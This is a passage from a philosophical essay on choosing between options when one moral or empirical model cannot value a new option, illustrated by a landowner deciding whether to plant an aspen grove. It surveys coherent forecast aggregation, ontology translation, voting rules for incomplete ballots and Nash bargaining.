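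If both models count plants in the same way, the grove's total is about 0.70 when each trunk counts as a plant and 0.65 when the whole grove counts as one. The grove beats the orchard on both completions, even though nobody has decided what a plant is. Maximalism adds a completion on which the first model counts the grove as one plant and the second counts its many small trunks separately. The grove's total is then about 0.48, below the orchard's, so the choice is undecided again. Carr gives a similar case, with two theories that agree about one source of value, and concludes that Maximalism is false as a general rule. The landowner should exclude the mixed completions if both models mean the same thing by "plant", and keep them if the models use the word differently.

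An agent may not know how her theories are connected, and a single extra pairing can make a forbidden option permissible. Carr therefore suggests doing without theories at this stage. The agent would divide her credence directly among hypotheses about the options, such as that one act is definitely better than another, or that neither is definitely better. She would then need no pairings, because each hypothesis already specifies how the options compare. But the landowner has half her credence in M1, which cannot evaluate aspens. To use Carr's method, she would first have to decide how to spread that half over hypotheses about the grove, and M1 as it stands does not specify how.

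## Deriving the missing value from what the model already says

M1's cell for the grove is empty, but its other judgements may imply something about the missing value. For example, if a forecaster gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.3, the probability of a dry day must be 0.7, even if the forecaster never stated it. If M1's other judgements fix the missing value in this way, the landowner does not need to borrow a number from M2 and M3 or choose one by convention. Most work on this idea concerns probabilities, because the laws of probability determine what follows from a given set of forecasts.

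### The closest coherent forecast

*Aggregating disparate estimates of chance* (Osherson and Vardi, 2006) considers a panel of experts who estimate the probabilities of different but related events. A set of probabilities is coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. In a coherent set, for example, two events cannot be more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all.

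*Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, by Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, includes an example with three judges who each skip one forecast. The last column shows the solution from Osherson and Vardi's method.

| Event | Alice | Bob | Chris | Average of available forecasts | Closest coherent forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* | 0.75 | 0.60 | none | 0.675 | 0.675 |
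| *q* | 0.20 | none | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| *p* and *q* | none | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Although each judge is coherent, the averages are not, because they make *p* and *q* together more likely than *q*. Osherson and Vardi's coherent approximation principle selects the coherent forecast with the smallest total squared distance from all the probabilities the judges gave. Missing judgements add nothing to this total. Here the principle raises the probability of *q* and lowers that of *p* and *q* together until both are 0.15. If every judge is coherent and assesses every event, the result is the plain average.

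Finding the exact solution can take far too long when there are many events. Predd and colleagues therefore divide the problem into small groups, such as a joint event and its two parts. Their program moves the forecasts in one group at a time to the nearest coherent values, cycling through the groups until the numbers settle. This guarantees coherence only within each group, but it combined 1,598 forecasts in about ten seconds, whereas an earlier method took hours.

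They tested the program on five existing data sets covering 160 people. Business students had made forecasts about share prices, other students about the economy, basketball fans about two Houston Rockets games, and Houston homeowners about local property and pollution. Each person had assessed 34 randomly selected events, 24 of them compounds such as "*p* or not *q*". The table gives Brier scores, which measure a forecast's squared error, so lower is better.

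| Data set | Original forecasts | Each person made coherent | Plain average | Coherent approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share prices | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economy | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| First game | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Second game | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Homeowners | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

The principle did best in every data set, though its lead over the plain average was small in some. Part of the improvement was certain in advance, because moving forecasts to the nearest coherent ones never worsens their Brier score. Predd and colleagues also measured how much more probability people gave to true events than to false ones. On that measure, the combined forecasts beat the individually corrected ones in only one data set.

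The experiment provides little evidence about people who choose not to assess an event. The researchers created the gaps by assigning events at random, and they scored each person only on the events that person had assessed. They did not test whether the method can recover what someone would have said about the other events. A later article by the same group, *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008), recommends the approach partly because it lets experts choose which events to assess, but the gaps left by those choices are not random.

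An agent whose models have different credences would also need to weight the distances. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* did this for about 16,000 people's forecasts of the 2008 American presidential election, giving more weight to people who seemed more credible, and found that the weighting made the combined forecasts more accurate.

### Benito's third number

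The principle has a flaw that matters for models that are missing a valuation. *Aggregating abstaining experts* (Pettigrew 2017) describes three possibilities, exactly one of which is true. Amira gives them probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. Benito gives the first 0.2 and the second 0.6, and has no forecast for the third. But the three must sum to 1, so he is committed to 0.2 for the third. With that value included, the unweighted average of the two experts' probabilities is 0.25, 0.6 and 0.15.

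The coherent approximation principle instead yields 0.2625, 0.6125 and 0.125. It uses only the forecasts that Benito stated, so the averages of the available forecasts are 0.25, 0.6 and 0.1, which leaves 0.05 to distribute. Half of this goes to the third possibility, because only Amira gave a forecast for it, and a quarter goes to each of the others. The result is closer to Amira's view than to Benito's merely because he left out a number that anyone could have worked out. Dividing each expert's distance by the number of forecasts they gave reduces this bias but does not remove it.

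Pettigrew therefore proposes a requirement he calls Agreement with Coherent Commitments. If each expert's stated probabilities leave exactly one coherent way to fill the gaps, then combining the original forecasts should give the same result as combining the completed ones. *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions* (Pettigrew 2022) calls this requirement Extension Invariance and proves that the principle violates it for every differentiable measure of distance.

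One objection is that Benito might have changed his other forecasts if he had thought of the third possibility. Someone who gives rain and sunshine 50% each may lower both on realising that it could be misty. Pettigrew replies that the requirement concerns what Benito's present forecasts commit him to, not what he would have thought with a longer list. This seems right for deciding what a model implies as it stands, but someone who completed the model might still change its other values.

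### When the commitments leave a range

Unlike Benito, many silent experts state too few probabilities to determine the missing one. Cleo gives only the first possibility a probability, 0.5, so the second could have anything from 0 to 0.5. Pettigrew's 2017 repair represents each expert by the set of all coherent completions of their probabilities. It measures a forecast's distance from that set by averaging the distances to the set's nearest and farthest members, then selects the forecast with the smallest total distance from all the experts. When there is only one completion, the repair automatically satisfies his requirement.

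For Amira and Cleo, he reports 0.4, 0.425 and 0.175, which is the plain average of Amira's forecast and Cleo's with the gap filled evenly (0.5, 0.25 and 0.25). He conjectures that the repair always gives the same result as filling gaps first and then averaging. But his figures are wrong. The forecast that minimises the distance as he defines it is about 0.4, 0.383 and 0.217, with a total distance of 0.197, compared with 0.202 for his answer. The two procedures therefore differ in this example, so the conjecture is false.

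By 2022 he had abandoned distances to sets. In his example, one expert states a probability only for the first of three possibilities, and another only for the second. Both probabilities are 0.8. Using the nearest completions produces 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which rules out the third possibility although neither expert did. Using the farthest produces 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, where 0.2 is the most the experts' forecasts allow for the third.

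His new rule completes each expert's forecast separately, then combines the results by averaging or another method. Among the completions that fit an expert's forecasts and evidence, it selects the one with the most entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread. If the experts have no other evidence, their forecasts become (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), which average to (0.45, 0.45, 0.1). For Amira and Cleo, the new rule gives (0.4, 0.425, 0.175).

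The result of spreading probability evenly depends on how the possibilities are divided, which is awkward if the division comes from a rival's ontology. Pettigrew mentions a climate scientist who gives a probability only to a sea-level rise of at least 60 cm by 2100, while a colleague distinguishes 60–80 cm, 80–100 cm and more than 100 cm. Suppose the first scientist's probability is 0.3. Spreading it evenly over the colleague's categories gives a rise of more than 100 cm a probability of 0.1, but the figure would have been 0.15 if the colleague had used a single category for 60–100 cm. In both cases, the first scientist is committed only to a probability between 0 and 0.3 for a rise of more than 100 cm.

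### Valuing the grove as a wood

Valuations are harder to derive than probabilities because they need not sum to a fixed total. M1's values for the meadow and the orchard don't determine the grove's value, so the landowner needs a judgement that connects the grove to something M1 can value.

A coarser description of the option may provide the missing value. M1 has no count for an aspen grove, but it may have a general value for "a wood", say 0.45. If she describes the grove as a wood and enters that value, the grove's total is 0.39 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.615, which beats the meadow's 0.57. This is easy, but it ignores the feature that made the grove a problem. The grove also fits other coarse descriptions, such as "a field planted with a single species". If M1 values such fields at 0.3, the grove's total is 0.54 and she keeps the meadow.

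She can sometimes derive the value more strictly. If M1 satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, its value for a coarsely described option is an average of its values for the more specific options that might result, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose a contractor offers to plant "a wood", which will be an ordinary wood with probability 0.8 and an aspen grove with probability 0.2. M1 values the offer at 0.45 and an ordinary wood at 0.35. The grove's value *x* must then satisfy

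0.45 = 0.8 × 0.35 + 0.2*x*, so *x* = 0.85

This inference is like the one about Benito's third number. M1 already implied 0.85, and the grove wins easily with 0.815.

However, any error in the offer's value is multiplied by five in the grove's value, because the grove accounts for only a fifth of the average. It is also unclear what the 0.45 covers. If the person who applied M1 was thinking only of ordinary woods, the offer should have had the value of an ordinary wood, 0.35. The calculation would then assign 0.35 to the grove too, for a total of 0.565, and the meadow would narrowly win. The grove's 0.35 would look like a commitment of M1, but nobody would have considered aspens in arriving at it. The derivation is sound only if the coarse judgement took the unfamiliar case into account, which is doubtful for a model that lacks the concepts to describe it.

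### De Blanc's map between corridors

De Blanc attempts a more general translation, based on the structure of two ontologies rather than on a judgement that happens to connect them. In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four squares. It can step left or right, and it stays put if it walks into an end wall. It can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It wants to stand at the right end, so that square has a utility of 1 and the others 0. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five squares, but its utility function covers only four.

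The method looks for a map that assigns each of the five new squares a probability distribution over the four old ones. It also looks for a second map in the opposite direction. A good pair of maps lets either model stand in for the other, which the method checks as follows:

1. Start from a new square and translate it into old squares.
2. Use the old model to predict the result of a step to the left or right.
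3. Translate that prediction back into new squares and compare it with the new model's own prediction.
4. Do the same in the opposite direction, starting from the old squares, and also compare what the two models predict that the agent will see.

A search program started with random maps and repeatedly made small changes that reduced the total mismatch. Different runs ended with different maps, and de Blanc kept the best of ten.

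In that result, each end of the new corridor corresponds to the same end of the old one. The new second square corresponds to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. The new middle square has no counterpart, so the map splits it almost evenly between the old second and third squares. Each new square then gets the average utility of the old squares it corresponds to. The right end gets 1 and the others get 0, which is what most people would expect. If the goal had been to stand on the old second square, the new middle square would have gotten about 0.5.

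The maps also show where the translation is weakest. If the agent translates a new square into old terms and back, the probability of returning to the same square is 1 for an end square, about 0.7 for the second and fourth squares, and only 0.28 for the middle square. The landowner could use the same check to find options whose translated values deserve little trust.

The method would be hard to apply to the grove. It compares predictions, but M1 is a theory of value, so she would have to use the assumptions about plants that underlie it. Under those assumptions, cutting down one plant leaves its neighbours alive. Felling one aspen trunk also leaves the others standing, which suggests that each trunk corresponds to a plant. But if a poison can spread through the shared roots and kill every trunk, the grove behaves like one plant in that respect. The best map would therefore depend on which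 actions the models include. De Blanc adds that the method is computationally impractical for large ontologies.

### Trunks or roots

The landowner can therefore reasonably translate the grove into M1's terms in two ways. With the values she used when deciding whether to wait a year, if she counts trunks, the grove gets 0.95 on M1 and a total of 0.865, so she plants aspens. If she counts root systems, it gets 0.05 on M1 and a total of 0.415, so she keeps the meadow.

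If every plant in the meadow and the orchard has its own root, these counts produce the same numbers for the familiar options, so M1's existing values give no reason to prefer either. They could if the meadow contained white clover, which spreads by runners, because whoever arrived at 0.7 for the meadow must have counted the clover somehow. If they counted every rooted shoot, M1 already contains a precedent for counting trunks, though no one stated it as a rule.

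The reason for valuing the number of plants may also help. If numbers matter because a varied population is more likely to survive a disease, thousands of genetically identical trunks add little, and she should count roots. If they matter because each living stem is worth something in itself, she should count trunks. Either way, she would be making explicit something already in the view she has 50% credence in. If she has no precedent and no reason that favours one count, both counts remain possible completions of M1.

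### Who may choose the translation?

When M1 leaves the choice open, whoever supplies the translation can strongly influence the result. Suppose the landowner asks a supporter of M2 to explain the grove in M1's terms. M2 assigns the grove a much higher value than the meadow, so its supporter will recommend counting trunks. M2 has a credence of 0.3 and the scale runs from 0 to 1, so M2's own valuation can change the grove's total by at most 0.3. The choice between trunks and roots changes the total by 0.45, so translating for M1 gives the supporter more influence over the grove's total than M2's credence does.

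An improbable model can gain even more. With zeros in the cells of the other three models, the scheme of the neighbour who believes in earth energy has a total of about 0.01. He might explain that each line of energy is a living individual, and so counts as a plant. If M1 then gives his scheme the maximum value of 1, the total rises to about 0.50. If he also translates energy into biomass and bird habitat, and the other two models give the scheme a value of 1 as well, the total is almost 1. His theory now determines the values entered for all the other models, although its credence is still only 0.01.

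The landowner can ask any translator to translate the familiar options too. She can reject the neighbour's way of counting if it does not reproduce M1's values of 0.7 for the meadow and 0.4 for the orchard. This test would catch a careless translation, but a determined advocate can design one that agrees with M1 wherever anyone can check and favours his scheme everywhere else.

A neutral translator is another possibility. *An agent framework for dynamic agent retraining* describes a community of software agents that use different ontologies and share an "Ontology Agent" that maps between them. An agent that doesn't recognise a term in a message, such as "pressure", can query the Ontology Agent for the corresponding term in its own ontology. This works well when a corresponding term exists, but the grove has two candidate terms, and even a neutral translator would have to choose between them.

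Pettigrew suggests that the lead author of a paper who has to fill in a colleague's missing opinion should attribute as little to the colleague as possible. Scientists have more freedom with their own opinions, which may go somewhat beyond their evidence because long experience gives them judgement that outsiders lack. By the same standard, a supporter of M2 may point out that M1 already counts clover by the shoot, since that is a fact about M1, but may not choose to count trunks just because M1 leaves the matter open.

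Pettigrew adds as little as possible by spreading probability evenly. If the landowner gives each count a probability of one half, M1's value for the grove is 0.5 and the grove wins with a total of 0.64. But a rival who prefers the meadow could propose two more counts, such as one that joins trunks into clumps and one that includes only trunks above a certain height. If these give the grove values of 0.1 and 0.15, its average value across the four counts falls to about 0.31, its total falls to about 0.55, and the meadow wins. To prevent this, the landowner could settle the list of acceptable counts and their probabilities before anyone works out which option wins under each count.

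## Silent delegates in votes and bargains

If the landowner cannot settle which number belongs in M1's cell, she might let her models vote or bargain instead. Voting doesn't require a number for every option, since a ballot can list only a favourite or rank only some of the options. But every voting or bargaining rule has to handle M1's missing valuation in some way, and how it does so often determines what she plants.

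### One vote per delegate

Newberry and Ord favour a parliament with proportional chances voting, in which each delegate has one vote and an option's assumed chance of winning is its share of the votes. The landowner's parliament has 50 delegates for M1, 30 for M2 and 20 for M3. Before any deals, M2's delegates vote for the grove and M3's for the orchard. M1's delegates can abstain, lend their votes to a proxy, or vote for the meadow, the best option they can value.

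| M1's delegates | A: meadow | B: orchard | N: aspen grove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote for the meadow | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Sit out | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Lend their votes to M2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Lend their votes to M3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Each of the three options wins in at least one row. A vote for the meadow is right if M1 would have valued the grove below 0.7, but M1's delegates don't know whether it would have. If they sit out, they give up M1's ranking of the meadow above the orchard, as in whole-decision abstention. Neither proxy reflects that ranking, because M2 and M3 both rank the orchard above the meadow. Splitting their votes between the two proxies in the ratio 3:2 gives the same result as sitting out.

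A rule that makes silent delegates sit out is also open to the thin-grove trick. When only the meadow and the orchard are available, each gets half the votes. If M3's delegates then propose the thin grove, M1's delegates have to sit out and the orchard gets every vote.

### Ballots with an option left off

Under the Borda count, delegates rank the options, and each option gets one point for every option ranked below it. M2 ranks the grove first, the orchard second and the meadow third. M3 ranks the orchard first, then the grove, then the meadow. M1 ranks the meadow above the orchard and does not rank the grove.

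If the landowner puts the grove last on M1's ballot, the totals weighted by credence are

A: 0.5 × 2 = 1.0

B: 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2

N: 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.8

and the orchard wins. If she counts only the options that M1 explicitly ranks below another, M1 gives the meadow one point and the orchard none. The totals become 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, and the grove wins. MacAskill's version, which also subtracts points for the options above, gives −0.5, −0.1 and 0.6 if the landowner ignores the pairs that M1 does not rank, so the grove wins again.

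Voting theorists call a ballot "truncated" if it omits some options, and they usually read the omission as a low opinion of those options. *Controlling Borda Elections by Adding or Deleting either Votes or Candidates* (2024) defines a top-truncated vote as one where the unranked candidates tie for last place. In *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026), which deals with elections held over several rounds, an unlisted candidate counts as unacceptable. Applied to M1, this reading is the ranking version of worst-case imputation.

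Real elections use several conventions for ballots that leave some candidates unranked. Fox and Bruyns (2025) describe three in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*. On a complete ballot with *n* candidates, all three give *n* points for first place and one point for last. On an incomplete ballot, the untreated count gives ranked candidates their usual points and the others zero. The modified count gives the top candidate only as many points as the ballot has names, so someone who ranks two candidates gives them 2 and 1. The averaged count, which Michael Dummett proposed, gives ranked candidates their usual points and divides the remaining points equally among the others.

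| Convention | M1's points for A, B, N | A | B | N | Winner | Winner if M1 also omits B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 3, 2, 0 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.3 | Orchard | Meadow |
| Averaged | 3, 2, 1 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.8 | Orchard | Grove |
| Modified | 2, 1, 0 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 | Orchard | Grove |

The orchard wins all three counts when M1 is silent only about the grove. But the result of the modified count depends on whether the scale starts at one or zero, which makes no difference when every ballot is complete. If it starts at zero, M1's ballot gives 1, 0 and 0 points, the same as when only explicit rankings are counted, and the grove wins.

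The last column shows what happens if M1's delegates also pretend to have no opinion of the orchard. Under the untreated count, they get the meadow, their favourite. Fox and Bruyns call this a truncation failure, meaning that some voters make their favourite win by ranking fewer candidates. They expect fewer such failures under the averaged count, and they cite a proof by Eric Kamwa that the modified count has none. Under both the averaged and modified counts, M1's delegates lose the orchard by pretending and get a grove they cannot value.

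This protection reduces the influence of voters who leave candidates unranked. With five candidates, a complete ballot gives out 15 points, while one that ranks three gives out 12 under the untreated count and only 6 under the modified count. Fox and Bruyns object that some voters then count for more than others, and they prefer the averaged count because every ballot gives out 15. The objection also applies to rival models, because under the modified count a model loses influence over the options it can rank whenever someone adds one it cannot.

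Other remedies require voters to rank all the options, or a minimum number of them. According to *Partially Informed Elections* (2023), some elections, including Australian ones, do not count incomplete ballots, partly to prevent manipulation. *The Computational Impact of Partial Votes on Strategic Voting* (2014) mentions that voters for the Tasmanian parliament must rank a minimum number of candidates, for a similar reason. M1's delegates could meet such a requirement only by inventing a rank for the grove.

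### Possible and necessary winners

Instead of choosing a convention, the landowner can consider every completion of M1's ranking, meaning every complete ballot that agrees with it. *Finding Possible Winners in Spatial Voting with Incomplete Information* (2025) describes the two standard problems, finding possible winners and finding necessary winners. A possible winner wins under at least one completion of the ballots, and a necessary winner wins under all of them.

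M1's ballot has three completions:

| M1's ranking | A | B | N | Borda winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grove, meadow, orchard | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.8 | Grove |
| Meadow, grove, orchard | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.3 | Grove |
| Meadow, orchard, grove | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | Orchard |

The grove and the orchard are possible winners, and there is no necessary winner. The meadow cannot win on any completion, although half of the delegates may rank it first. If the landowner accepts the Borda count, she can therefore drop the meadow without deciding how to count aspens.

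Under maximin, another voting rule, she could not drop the meadow. Maximin compares the options two at a time and scores each option by its support in its worst comparison. *Characterizing Necessary Losers to Explain Tournaments Solutions* (2026) studies options that lose whatever the missing comparisons turn out to be. Its test for maximin assumes that an option wins all its missing comparisons. The option can still win if its known opponents then never have more than half of the votes. The meadow's only certain opponents, M2 and M3, have exactly half, so it can still win. If M1 ranks the grove last, the meadow ties with the orchard for first place.

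*New Candidates Welcome!* (Chevaleyre, Lang and colleagues, 2011) studies a more extreme gap, where candidates join after everyone has voted and no ballot ranks them. In its example, 13 voters each choose one favourite from three candidates, who get 6, 4 and 3 votes. When one newcomer joins, the candidate with 4 votes can tie for first if two of the leader's supporters switch to the newcomer. The candidate with 3 votes cannot, because three of the leader's supporters and one of the runner-up's would have to switch, giving the newcomer 4 votes.

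For the Borda count, Chevaleyre and colleagues prove that newcomers help a given candidate most if every voter ranks them directly below that candidate. On each ballot, each newcomer then adds one point to the candidate's lead over rivals ranked lower and doesn't change the gap to rivals ranked higher. If *x* trails *z* by *d* points, and *m* voters prefer *x* to *z*, then *x* needs at least *d*/*m* newcomers to catch up. If no voter prefers *x* to *z*, *x* can never catch up. In one of their examples with four voters, one candidate leads another by 9 points to 8. Only one voter prefers the second candidate, but the gap is one point, so one newcomer is enough for a tie.

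An option that no model can value may therefore change the order of two options that all of them can value, and Chevaleyre and colleagues note that necessary winners will be rare when new candidates join. Finding the possible Borda winners is also NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast for every large case, although the problem is easy if the only gaps come from newcomers. Chevaleyre and colleagues also report hardness results for some other rules when votes have unequal weights, as they do when the weights are credences. But with three options and one silent model, the landowner can list the cases.

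### A product with a missing factor

In the weighted Nash bargain of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, an option's score is the product of the models' gains over the disagreement point, each raised to the power of that model's credence. An option is a contender only if it leaves no model worse off than at the disagreement point. (The 2019 version of their work tentatively preferred averaging, but the abstract of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's published 2024 version calls the comparison an open question.)

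Suppose that the disagreement point is worth 0 to every model. The familiar options then score

A: 0.7^0.5 × 0.4^0.3 × 0.5^0.2 = 0.553

B: 0.4^0.5 × 0.6^0.3 × 0.7^0.2 = 0.505

The grove's known factors are 0.9^0.3 and 0.6^0.2, which multiply to 0.875. Its score depends on what the landowner does about M1:

| Treatment of M1's factor | Score of the grove | Gain it assumes for M1 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0 | 0 |
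| Leave the factor out | 0.875 | 1 |
| Renormalise the exponents to 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.765 | 0.765 |

The worst-case treatment gives M1 a veto. In an average, a zero from M1 takes away at most half a point, and a zero from a model with a credence of 0.0001 takes away almost nothing. In the product, zero raised to any positive power is still zero, so even the least probable model on her list can block an option that it cannot evaluate. If every option has one such model, every score is zero and the rule cannot choose between the options.

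The veto depends on the gain being exactly zero. If a model with a credence of 0.0001 gets a gain of one millionth instead, its factor is about 0.999 and the grove's score barely falls. The landowner could therefore avoid vetoes from improbable models by replacing zero with a very small positive number such as this, but at that gain a model with a credence of 0.5 would still lower the grove's score a thousandfold.

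An omitted term in a sum counts as 0, the worst value on her scale, but an omitted factor in a product counts as 1, the best. The result also depends on M1's units. If M1 scored fields from 0 to 100, the meadow's score would be ten times higher, at 5.53, and the grove would lose because its score would stay at 0.875. The Nash rule normally needs no common scale, because changing one model's units multiplies every option's score by the same amount, but this no longer holds when M1's factor is missing from one option.

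Renormalising the exponents loses it as well. The grove's 0.765 also falls far below 5.53. Under this treatment, the result is unaffected by a change of units only if the same change applies to all the models. As in an average, renormalising fills in the missing gain from the other models' gains, here with their weighted geometric mean. Any fixed gain above about 0.40 for M1 would let the grove beat the meadow, compared with a threshold of 0.36 in the average.

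A related veto can arise even when no values are missing. In slides for a talk, *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, Greaves notes that the Nash approach "falls near-silent" once the agent has any credence in a theory that values all outcomes equally. Such a theory gains nothing from any agreement, so every product is zero. Greaves calls this bad and suggests that it marks a difference between real bargaining and moral uncertainty. The landowner can safely leave out such a theory because that removes the same factor from every option's score. With M1, she would remove a factor from the grove's score but keep it in the other two.

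### When a delegate cannot value disagreement

No one can observe what would happen if moral theories failed to agree, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat the disagreement point as a choice and list several candidates. A gap in M1's valuations causes problems for each candidate.

One candidate is the "anti-utopia point", where every model gets the lowest value it assigns to any available option. If the landowner ignores the grove, M1's lowest value is 0.4, for the orchard, so the orchard gives M1 no gain and scores zero. If M1 had valued the grove at 0, its lowest value would be 0 and the orchard would score 0.28. The orchard's score changes even though every model can value the orchard.

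Another is the "random dictator point", a lottery in which each model's favourite has a chance equal to the model's credence. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that it is not well defined if a theory has two equally good favourites. A silent model creates a further problem. If M1's favourite is the meadow, the lottery gives the meadow a chance of 0.5, the grove 0.3 and the orchard 0.2. It is worth 0.59 to M2 and 0.57 to M3. To M1, it is worth

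0.5 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.3*x* = 0.43 + 0.3*x*

where *x* is the missing value. M2 would reject the meadow, which it values at only 0.4. M1 would reject the orchard whatever *x* is. M2 and M3 would both accept the grove, and M1 would accept it if *x* is at least 0.61. But if *x* is above 0.7, the grove is M1's favourite, and the lottery changes to 0.8 for the grove and 0.2 for the orchard. That is worth 0.62 to M3, which therefore rejects the grove at 0.6. So M1 has to value the grove highly enough to accept it, but not so highly that M3 would rather take its chances.

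The disagreement point could also be fixed from outside, for example as doing nothing. M1 can value doing nothing while the field is a meadow. Once the landowner has planted aspens, doing nothing means keeping a grove, which M1 cannot value, so it cannot calculate its gain from any option, including the meadow and the orchard.

The safest choice is a disagreement point that every model can value, even if it is artificial. A contributor to *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, an online attempt to make the parliament precise, proposed using the worst outcome for each theory or the conduct of a typical person as the disagreement point. Another replied that only the outcome without trade could be justified, and proposed the random dictator lottery. The landowner could use a bare field, since almost any model would give it a plant count of zero. But she would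 be choosing it for convenience, and a different disagreement point could change the agreement.

### Trading votes on something one cannot describe

Negotiation is meant to let a model give way where it has little at stake and get its way where it has a lot. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give a budget either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She is evenly split between two theories:

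| Choice | Utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If she handles the two decisions separately, the Nash rule has her toss a coin for each. If she combines them, she can follow common-sense morality on the killing and utilitarianism on the money, and each theory gets 9.

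Now suppose common-sense morality has no valuation for reducing extinction risk. Its delegate can no longer tell that giving way on the money would lose only 1 point, so the delegate has no basis for accepting a trade that would have been good for both sides.

M1's delegates face the same difficulty in the landowner's parliament, but they can calculate limits on how a trade would affect M1. If M2 asks them to move their 50 votes from the meadow to the grove, M1's expected value changes by 0.5 × (*x* − 0.7), which lies between a loss of 0.35 and a gain of 0.15. They can safely accept any concession on another decision that is worth at least 0.35 to M1. If they accept one worth only 0.1, they are assuming that *x* is at least 0.5. The smallest concession they will accept therefore implies an imputed value for *x*.

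M1's delegates can judge some offers without such an assumption. If M3 asks them to vote for the orchard instead of the meadow, the grove's chance stays at 0.3, so its unknown value *x* cancels. M1's expected value falls by 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, and its delegates can bargain as usual. In general, a silent delegate can judge any deal that leaves the chance of the unfamiliar option unchanged.

Missing valuations affect how many decisions a parliament should combine. Newberry and Ord say that a parliament that handles narrow decisions one at a time can end up with a series of choices that is worse than another series according to every theory. Combining decisions gives the delegates more to trade, but it also makes each model more likely to be unable to value some part of a package. If a model can value nine options in ten, and its gaps are unrelated, it can fully value only about 35% of packages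 of ten options.

Delegates who fail to agree can waste everything they have to spend. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) imagine Jane, who is equally torn between a view on which creating happy people is good and one on which creating people is bad. If she divides her savings between a fertility charity and a contraception charity, the gifts cancel. Both views approve of buying bed nets against malaria, but each would rather fund its own charity whatever the other does. Kaczmarek and colleagues argue that representatives of the two views should bargain and agree on bed nets. A representative with no valuation for bed nets could not tell that this agreement was better than letting the gifts cancel.

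### Pretending to have no view

If a rule is generous to delegates who report no valuation, a delegate may claim to have none when it has one. This can be very effective under the Nash rule, but it usually gains the delegate nothing under proportional chances voting, because delegates who abstain lose their votes.

Suppose someone completes M1 and it values the grove at 0.95. The grove's Nash score is then 0.85, well ahead of the others. M3's delegates want the orchard, and they announce that they cannot value the grove or the meadow. If silence counts as a gain of zero, both options score zero and the orchard wins with 0.505. M3 has a credence of only 0.2, and a delegate with a hundredth of that credence could do the same. If M2's delegates reply by claiming they can value only the grove, every option scores zero.

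If the landowner instead leaves out missing factors, delegates can benefit from staying silent about their favourite option. Suppose M1 values the grove at 0.5, so the grove leads the meadow by 0.62 to 0.55. M1's delegates prefer the meadow but claim they cannot value it. Without their factor, the meadow scores 0.66 and wins. Renormalised exponents are harder to exploit, because the other models' gains replace the missing one. A delegate's silence can then raise its favourite's score only if the others gain more from that option than it does, and can lower a rival option's score only if the others gain less from the rival than it does.

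Newberry and Ord address dishonesty in general by noting that the delegates are imaginary, so the agent can stipulate that they do not misrepresent their preferences. Bostrom similarly wanted to rule out blackmail, though he admitted, in a comment quoted in the *Polymath-style attack*, that he had no full specification of what to rule out. The stipulation works if the landowner plays all the parts herself and knows what each model implies. It doesn't help if she relies on advisers to speak for the models, because she may be unable to tell whether a model really lacks a valuation or an adviser is claiming so to gain an advantage. It also doesn't help if the rule gives M1 a veto and she, being fond of the meadow, never decides how M1 should count aspens.
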